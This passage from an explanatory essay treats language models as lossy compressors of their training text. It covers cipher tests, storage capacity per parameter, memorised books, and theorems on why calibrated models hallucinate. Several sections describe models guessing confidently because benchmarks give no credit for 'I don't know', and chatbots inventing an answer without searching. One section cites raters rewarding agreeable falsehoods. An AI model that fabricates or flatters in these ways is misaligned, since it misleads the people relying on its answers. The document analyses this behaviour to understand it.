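If the loss is 3 bits per token, that is an increase of about 0.003%. A model without the ability could offset this increase by predicting commas slightly better. If one token in 20 is a comma, saving 0.002 bits on each would be enough.

Training can still produce rare abilities. Over ten trillion tokens, saving 0.0001 bits per token adds up to a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, so a belief-tracking routine that takes less space than that would shorten the total description, and training may well produce one. But we would have to test for it separately, with stories in which the guess and the belief lead to different words.

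### Ciphers and likely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the task, the input or the correct answer was probable, even in tasks where probability doesn't affect which answer is correct. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Decoding follows the same rule whatever the message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. Their other results include these:

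| What they varied | Task for GPT-4 | Correct, probable case | Correct, improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |

A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes. GPT-4 perfectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A reader without the original would not notice this error, just as with the Xerox copier's clean 8.

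The 13% accuracy on unlikely messages also shows some ability, because a model that only recalled familiar sentences would get almost none of them right. GPT-4 must have been doing more than looking up stored answers, though it was far from applying a rule that works equally well for every message. It carried out some of the shifting, unreliably, and filled in likely wording where it went wrong.

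### Reasoning models and rarer tests

This pattern partly persists in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which learned through reward to write out intermediate steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on this model. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

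Some tasks were also difficult for the model despite its near-perfect scores. It wrote far more intermediate text for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", the model did clearly better in alphabetical order than in reverse. The researchers suggest that the model's intermediate steps may be biased towards likely text, since it generates them the same way as its other text.

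The reasoning models of early 2025 also struggled with the cipher. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), QwQ-32B still failed on messages made of random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but only after generating repeated doubts about the answer because it "does not make sense in English". It then worked through the steps of an encoding correctly but got the result wrong. The R1 results are single examples, and stronger models have appeared since. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions help most on uncommon shifts, so part of the weakness comes from the instructions.

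The results for grammar are more mixed. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one as the words become rarer. On one kind of passive sentence, the average accuracy of seven base models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. On sentences like "the ice melted", where the subject is the thing affected, it barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.5%. The models may not have seen a rare verb used in the construction being tested, so a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that they lack the grammatical rule.

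*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five frontier models on programming problems in deliberately awkward languages, which have between 340 and over 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. In the rarest languages, the models struggled to write valid code, while in the less rare ones they mostly failed to turn a correct idea into a working program. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that coding agents, which can write and run programs as they work, adapt by metaprogramming, or writing programs that write the code. They can then do most of their work in a language they handle well.

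## How much of the training text the parameters hold

One way to test the claim that a model's parameters are a lossy copy of its training text is to measure how much they can hold. Researchers have trained networks on data whose information content they knew exactly, then calculated how many bits each parameter can store at most. Two widely cited estimates are about 2 and about 3.6.

### Facts about invented people

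Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer's location fixed a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so each person's attributes contain

log2(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 46.6 bits

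A pronoun adds one more bit, and the choice of name adds several. A million such people come to roughly 55 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li turned each record into a short biography, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the order of the sentences. The wording changed almost every time a person appeared, so a network gained little by storing the wording and had to store the facts. A network that gives all 67,200 dates equal probability has stored nothing about someone's birthday, while one that is certain of the right date has stored all 16 bits. The researchers used the accuracy of each network's predictions to calculate the minimum information it must hold, then divided that by its number of parameters.

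Networks of many sizes and several designs stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not lower this figure, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7. The networks could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had stored more than strings of words.

The networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was filler, the networks stored about 20 times less of the useful material at 100 exposures. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. Web text is full of filler and most facts in it are rare, so 2 bits per parameter is probably too high an estimate for the factual knowledge in an ordinary language model.

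### Random data

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used training data with no patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each sequence contains 704 bits. No sequence helps to predict another, so if an arithmetic coder using the trained network's predictions needs only 300 bits to encode a training sequence, the parameters must hold the other 404.

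They trained small networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The amount stored rose with the size of the set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to nearly 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not storing data. These figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more.

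The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The random-data test counts every bit the network holds about its training data. The biography test counts only the facts, although the same parameters also have to handle the grammar and connect a name with each attribute in any order. The amount of repetition also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so each sequence in a set of 36,000 came up about 57,000 times. Neither team ran both tests on the same networks, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

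### Memorisation and generalisation in real text

With real text, it is harder to say what a model has stored. As Morris and colleagues point out, a model that gives the right value for 2^100 may have calculated it. They therefore compared each trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. If L(x) is the code length of a passage x under a given model, then

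unintended memorisation of x = L_ref(x) − min(L_ref(x), L_model(x))

Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one. The trained model has memorised 50 bits of the passage, because general knowledge of such text doesn't account for the saving. Anything else it has learned about the passage counts as generalisation.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. As the amount of text grew, unintended memorisation rose until the models reached their storage limit, and then it fell. The loss on new text got worse as the training set approached the limit, then improved quickly once it passed the limit. One explanation is that a model that cannot store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

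But part of the fall follows from how the score is defined. A small model trained on a lot of text predicts most passages worse than a large reference model does, so its score for those passages is zero whatever it has stored about them. The fall therefore means only that less of the information in the parameters is specific to individual passages, not that they hold less information in total.

Two other results support this. When trained on enough text, the models completed passages from their training data word for word no more often than passages they had never seen. The loss also no longer showed whether an average passage had been in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well the loss identifies training passages and checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that identification will be no better than chance once a model has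 trained on about 100 tokens per parameter.

### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Commercial models are far beyond that point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, gives a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, and the smallest model has 8 billion parameters. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter,

8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

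29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

A token of ordinary text is about four characters long and takes up about 32 bits, so the text is about 16,000 times larger than the storage available for it. By comparison, an uncompressed picture is perhaps ten times larger than a typical JPEG of it.

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from networks at least 400 times smaller than this model, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if every bit of every 16-bit parameter stored training text, the model would hold less than 0.01 bits per token, and the ratio of training text to storage would still be nearly 4,000 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore can't be a copy of its training text the way a JPEG is a copy of a picture.

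Yet the model predicts that text well, so it must use what it stores many times over. If training reduces the number of bits needed to encode a token from 16 to 3, it saves 195 trillion bits over 15 trillion tokens, or almost 7,000 for every bit of storage. Only information that applies to very many passages, such as spelling, grammar and common facts, can save that much.

A ratio in the thousands doesn't have to mean that much of value is lost. In one version of their experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 biographies of each of a million people. The text filled 22 gigabytes, over 3,000 times the size of the facts in it, which come to about 7 megabytes. A network that kept only those facts would still have everything its makers wanted it to learn.

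Even with this average, a model can store some text exactly. If it can encode text at 3 bits per token, 29 billion bits would hold nearly 10 billion tokens word for word, or about 100,000 books. That would be less than a thousandth of the training text and would leave no storage for anything else, but the model could easily hold a few hundred books in full.

### Which books the models hold

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much text from 200 books is stored in 14 models whose parameters are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers, including Meta, used for training. The near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book that Lemley and Cooper describe comes from this study.

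The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every position they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. That may sound low, but over 50 tokens it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Their measure for a whole book is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised passage. For Llama 3.1 70B, the results included these:

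| Book | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |
| *Great Big Beautiful Life*, published after training ended | 0%, apart from the copyright notice |

The 2025 novel served as a control. Every passage in it, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations, was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold, so fluent guessing can't explain the other results. For 43% of *Harry Potter*, the model would produce the exact continuation at least half the time.

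An average does not show any of this. When Cooper and colleagues tested passages drawn at random from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of them. The figure was below 2% for most of the 200 books they studied, but they chose half of those books deliberately, including many popular titles, so the 200 are not a representative sample of the collection.

A JPEG file usually has one quality setting for the whole picture, and every part loses some detail. These models, by contrast, have kept some books almost perfectly and hardly any of the wording of most others. Lack of room can't explain the difference, because at 3 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes 300,000 bits, about a millionth of what 70 billion parameters could hold at 3.6 bits each.

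Repetition is a more likely reason. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that appear all over the internet. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, which may be why they found no sign of memorised passages in their largest training sets. Training methods also matter. DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 4% to 6% of *The Alchemist*, and newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones.

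A model with a low score on a book may still have stored some of it. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the share they could recover rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. They could not recover other passages however much of the preceding text they supplied. The test also detects only exact wording, so a model could score zero on a novel and still have stored its plot.

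In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) extended the measure to continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model produced the exact text with a probability of 14%, while the exact text and two close variants had a combined probability of 36%. In a test on Wikipedia text, the share of passages memorised by OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near copies were counted. Some passages with no chance of an exact copy had a probability of over 85% for a near copy.

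These near copies are the closest thing in a language model to a blurry JPEG, since each is recognisably the original passage with small details changed. Counting them nearly doubles the share of tested Wikipedia passages that are memorised, but the share is still below 3%. The 2026 method gives lower bounds, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

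If storage is limited, the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate how large it is. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first published in April, uses this to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The test has 1,400 questions about things a model can't work out, such as when a little-known museum opened or which field a minor computer scientist works in. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity and gave them to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. If A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, and N is the number of parameters in billions, then

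A ≈ α log10 N + β

In the revised paper, α is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 points higher. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Li estimates the size of a closed model by putting its score into the formula and solving for N.

A five-point difference in score then corresponds to a factor of two in estimated size. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% range extended by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only a few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, so estimates at that size rest on very little data.

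The straight line also results partly from the test's design. Li assigned a question to a tier if a chosen model answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. The five open models used for this range from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and each is on average 6.7 times as large as the one before. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, or 14.3 points, so from the design alone we would expect a gain of about 17 points for a tenfold increase in size. But the design didn't guarantee that models from 19 developers would lie so close to the line.

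The method assumes that the models had similar training data and that they answer when they can. The second assumption often fails. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, against 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower on the test, which under the formula would imply a model about 22 times smaller.

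The first version of the paper had more serious problems. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran its code in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper stated otherwise. That version deducted points for wrong answers, and small models guess more, so the error raised small models' scores and inflated the sizes inferred for the largest models. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the top closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion.

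Li, who had produced the first version in about four days with coding agents, replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer deducts points, leaves out 89 faulty questions and gives ranges. Its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is still about three times the corrected estimate, so these figures are not reliable evidence of any particular model's size.

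Newer open models do not know noticeably more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, a result that held up under every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran. In Li's revised data, which cover 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends heavily on reasoning, they rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have found ways to fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, but apparently not more facts of this kind.

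## Factual knowledge: what is fitted and why it fails

A model has to store obscure facts one by one, but it learns them the same way it learns spelling and grammar, by adjusting the probability it assigns to the next token.

### How a fact enters a model

Suppose the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" appears many times in the training text. At first, the network gives "Canberra" about the same probability as any other token. Each time the sentence appears, training changes the parameters slightly to make "Canberra" more probable after those words. If its probability rises from 1/1,024 to 1/2, encoding the name takes 1 bit instead of 10 at every later mention.

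A model fits false sentences in the same way as true ones. If one page in ten named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the predictor with the lowest log loss would give "Sydney" a probability of about 0.1. A system that picked words at random in proportion to these probabilities would make the mistake about one time in ten.

Common facts get more of these adjustments than rare ones. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. When the researchers removed the relevant documents and retrained a model, its accuracy on those questions fell, so the documents were at least part of the cause.

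In the same year, Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. One such pair was Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Training on text that mentions the actor first raises the probability of her name given his, but does little to raise the separate probability of his name given hers.

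The same models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the weakness was in what training had stored. Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the reversal curse in 2024 by also training models on text in reverse order. The curse therefore results from the order in which people write facts down.

### What a compressor learns first

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, derived the effect of frequency from the two-part code. For a text x, they consider the function

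h(c) = the smallest −log2 P(x) that any model of at most c bits can achieve

If the model is limited to a few bits, the best one captures grammar, which recurs in every sentence and so saves the most bits across the whole text. A larger model can add common facts, and an even larger one can add rare facts. Anything the model leaves out must go in the second part of the code, the encoded data.

To turn this into predictions, Pan and colleagues assume that facts follow two regularities found in word counts. Under Heaps's law, the number of different words in a text grows more slowly than the text's length, roughly as that length raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.7. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, so a few words are very common and most are rare. Pan and colleagues also assume that the grammar stays a fixed size however much text there is.

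Their formal model generates mentions of facts one at a time. If the text has already made n mentions of K different facts, the next mention is of

- a fact already mentioned m times, with probability (m − α)/(n + β)
- a new fact, with probability (β + αK)/(n + β)

where α and β are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.7, β is 1, and the text has made 100 mentions of 10 facts. A fact with 40 mentions has a 39% chance of coming up next, and a fact with one mention has a 0.3% chance. There is an 8% chance of a new fact. Common facts therefore pull further ahead, but new ones never stop arriving.

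Pan and colleagues then prove a limit on how far the best possible predictor's loss exceeds the unavoidable minimum. After N sentences, leaving out logarithmic factors, the excess per sentence is at most about

A/N^(1−α) + B/N

The first term comes from facts and the second from grammar, and A and B depend on how complicated the facts and the grammar are. If α is 0.7, a hundred times more text cuts the grammar term by a factor of 100 but the fact term only by a factor of 4. A model should therefore learn grammar early and keep learning facts slowly, starting with the most frequent.

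Pan and colleagues worked out how an ideal model with a fixed number of bits should divide them among facts, and found a sharp frequency threshold. The model uses enough bits on each fact above the threshold to make the remaining prediction loss small, but stores nothing about facts below it, because the same bits reduce loss more when used for other facts. Even if a rare fact appears many times in training, the model won't store it if more frequent facts fill the available storage.

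They tested this on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, except that some people appeared far more often than others. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many times it went through the data. They also trained networks on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu and tested them on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. Small networks again failed on subjects below a certain level of popularity, and the cutoff was lower for larger networks.

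The threshold of 508 applies only to that network and dataset. On the real text, Pan and colleagues used an item's popularity as a stand-in for its frequency, so that test is less exact. Their theory also treats facts as independent, and it doesn't cover facts that a model could infer from others.

A chatbot lacks the second part of the code, so it has to fill in the rare facts with likely wording. This is close to what Chiang meant by a compression artefact.

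### Birthdays that the text never mentions

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a calibrated model would generate falsehoods even with unlimited storage. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z each also have, on average, probability z in the source of the training text.

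Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day meets it, though her forecasts are useless. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, because a model that gave a group of statements too much or too little probability could lower its log loss by rescaling those probabilities.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about people who appear at least twice, and 20 million are about people who appear exactly once. What fraction of further birthday statements from the same source will be about someone new?

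The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 building on an idea of Alan Turing's, is the share of statements in the sample that appear exactly once, or 20% here. This works because we can treat a statement removed at random from the text as the next one to arrive. The rest of the text lacks that person only if the statement was their only mention, which has a 20% chance.

A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements about people it has never encountered. Nothing in the text favours one date over another for these people. Only one date in 365 is right, so the share of false statements is about

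0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

The errors are about people who never appear in the text. The number who appear once only helps estimate how many are missing. A model could store all 100 million dates and still make these errors. It could avoid them by repeating only what it had seen, but then it would give zero probability to a fifth of future birthday statements, and its log loss on them would be infinite.

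The theorem holds for any network design and any training method. With probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. It assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the world doesn't change, and that all the unseen possibilities are equally likely to be true. It applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, since a rule settles it.

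The bound is too loose to be useful for the birthday example. With 364 false dates for every true one, the third term is 300/364, or 82%, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from. The bound is more useful for facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where, and on which day.

### Generating and judging

A year later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a more general argument that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". The argument starts from the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

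Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. To test how well a model recognises validity, take half the test items from the source of the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, and draw the other half at random from E. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. Then

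error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the source gives them.

The proof relates each misjudgement to the text the model generates. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model accepts an error, it also generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, so the error's share of the generated text is at least twice its share of the test.

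If the model instead rejects valid statements, the source gives some probability to statements below the model's threshold. A calibrated model must give the statements below its threshold the same total probability. The valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the probability below the threshold must go to errors.

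For arbitrary facts, the 2025 paper derives a much tighter bound than the one from 2024. If s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and N is the number of examples, then for birthdays

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20%, N is 100 million and there is no miscalibration, the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most 20.1% in this case, so the Good–Turing estimate is close to the best possible.

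The inequality also covers mistakes with other causes. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the model was badly suited to the task, probably because it reads tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Two causes of false statements

Chiang's explanation applies only when the training text contained the missing detail, whereas the birthday argument concerns details the text never contained. The two causes also need different remedies. A larger model could store facts that fell below Pan and colleagues' threshold, but it couldn't learn the birthday of someone its training text never mentions.

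Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so few titles appear online only once, and the theorem gives no reason to expect many false references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited storage may be the cause, which would make these errors the kind that Chiang described.

A model may also fail to learn facts that its training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed hundreds of exposures to store facts efficiently, so a model is unlikely to learn a date that appears once in 15 trillion tokens. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore a minimum for pretrained models, and their actual error rates on obscure facts should be higher.

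### Objections to the theorem

The 2024 version has no prompts, which is a large simplification for chat systems. Its definition of hallucination is also unusual. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. It nevertheless defends the result, arguing that more realistic assumptions would preserve or strengthen the conclusion. The 2025 version adds prompts but assumes that users ask questions in the same mix as the training text.

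More importantly, the theorem applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala themselves warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

Others have claimed that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the right answer as hallucination, so a system that often declines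 to answer would fail their test even if it never stated a falsehood.

### Why models keep guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know" or similar answers.

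They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, then answering is worthwhile only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested part of this argument on four leading models of 2025. Using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, they compared each model's normal answers with its answers under a simple check. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined otherwise. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

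| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, by about two thirds for three of them. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an ordinary leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions included the scoring rules, models scored higher with the check than without it. When errors carried no penalty, they used the check to choose the better of two answers instead of declining to answer.

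This shows that the scoring method affects which system looks better, but not that benchmarks cause hallucination, because the researchers only prompted finished models and didn't train any under the new rules. They also concede that people asking ordinary questions rarely say how sure they want the answer to be. Benchmarks aren't the only influence on post-training, either. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which can reward a confident falsehood however a benchmark is scored.

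### Search, refusals and newer models

A search tool lets the model read an answer instead of recalling it. This helps with facts the model had no room to store and facts its training text lacked. Kalai and Vempala note that a database can help even if it contains only the training text, since it makes up for limited storage. They also see no statistical reason for errors about a document in the prompt, because one can check the answer against the document.

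A search tool only helps if the model uses it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat systems what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each invented a different answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", without searching the web. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Search also can't find a birthday that nobody has published. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions, like that one, are unanswerable.

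Some second-hand figures exist for 2026 models. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis calculates these percentages by dividing a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including refusals. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 0.86 × 43%, or 37%, of them. The website treats the 86% as a share of all the questions and therefore reports 1.51 false answers for every correct one, when the figure should be about 0.65.

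The rates are mainly useful for measuring how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. The three models' rates differ by more than a factor of two, so developers have considerable control over guessing.

### Whether a model knows the facts it stores

Some philosophers count a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. By this standard, a model has a good claim to know the capital of Australia. Many people named it correctly in the text the model learned from, and if the capital had been Melbourne, they would have written "Melbourne" and the model would have learned that. A lucky guess at a stranger's birthday does not count as knowledge, because such guesses are wrong 364 times out of 365.

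Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such conflicting answers as a sign that there is no stable belief behind them. But they are evidence only about facts the model lacks, since a person who had to guess three times might also give three dates. They don't establish the broader objection that a model has no beliefs at all.

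The reversal curse is a better argument that language models lack beliefs. Anyone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also believes that he is her son, but GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent and not the parent's famous child. Still, if a model answers correctly in both directions, however the question is worded, it gives the same evidence of knowledge that we would normally accept from a person.

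Another objection is that someone who knows a fact can usually tell it from a guess, but models have some of this ability too. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected false statements from a model's internal activity, its probabilities or its answers to further questions. In the SimpleQA test, checking for agreement raised the share of GPT-5's answers that were correct from about 53% to 75%, so the model could detect many of its own errors, though it didn't do so by default.

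For arbitrary facts, recognising that an answer is missing is also the main ability that can extend to unfamiliar cases. A list of capitals, for example, contains no rule that would supply a missing one. The models of 2025 were still poor at recognising when they lacked an answer. When the instructions set a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models in the SimpleQA test scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

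## Arithmetic and world models: stored cases, shortcuts or rules

A network has to store the names of capital cities one by one, but it could learn arithmetic either by storing answers or by finding the rule.

### When the rule is shorter than the table

There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. Each answer is between 0 and 1,998 and takes about 11 bits to store, so a table of all the answers takes about 11 million bits. A program that adds column by column and carries takes well under 10,000 bits and works for numbers of any length.

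A large model could still store the table. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it would fill about 3 million parameters, a tiny part of an 8-billion-parameter model. But the same table for numbers below a million has a trillion entries of 21 bits each and would fill nearly 6 trillion parameters. The case for a rule therefore gets stronger as the numbers in the training text get longer.

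Compression doesn't always favour the rule, though. If the text contains only 50 different sums, listing their answers takes 550 bits, which may be fewer than the program needs. The rule may also be hard for the network to express, because a network performs a fixed number of steps for each token, whereas a carry may have to pass through every column of a long sum. A shortcut that is right in 99 cases out of 100 also saves almost all the bits that the exact rule would.

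### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small network that first stored answers and later learned a rule. Its task was modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. The network added numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7.

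This clock has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the trained network's method from its parameters. The network converts each number into a rotation. On a clock with 113 positions, 100 becomes a turn of 318.6 degrees and 20 a turn of 63.7 degrees. These add up to 382.3 degrees, which is a full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7.

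The network works with sines and cosines instead of angles, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

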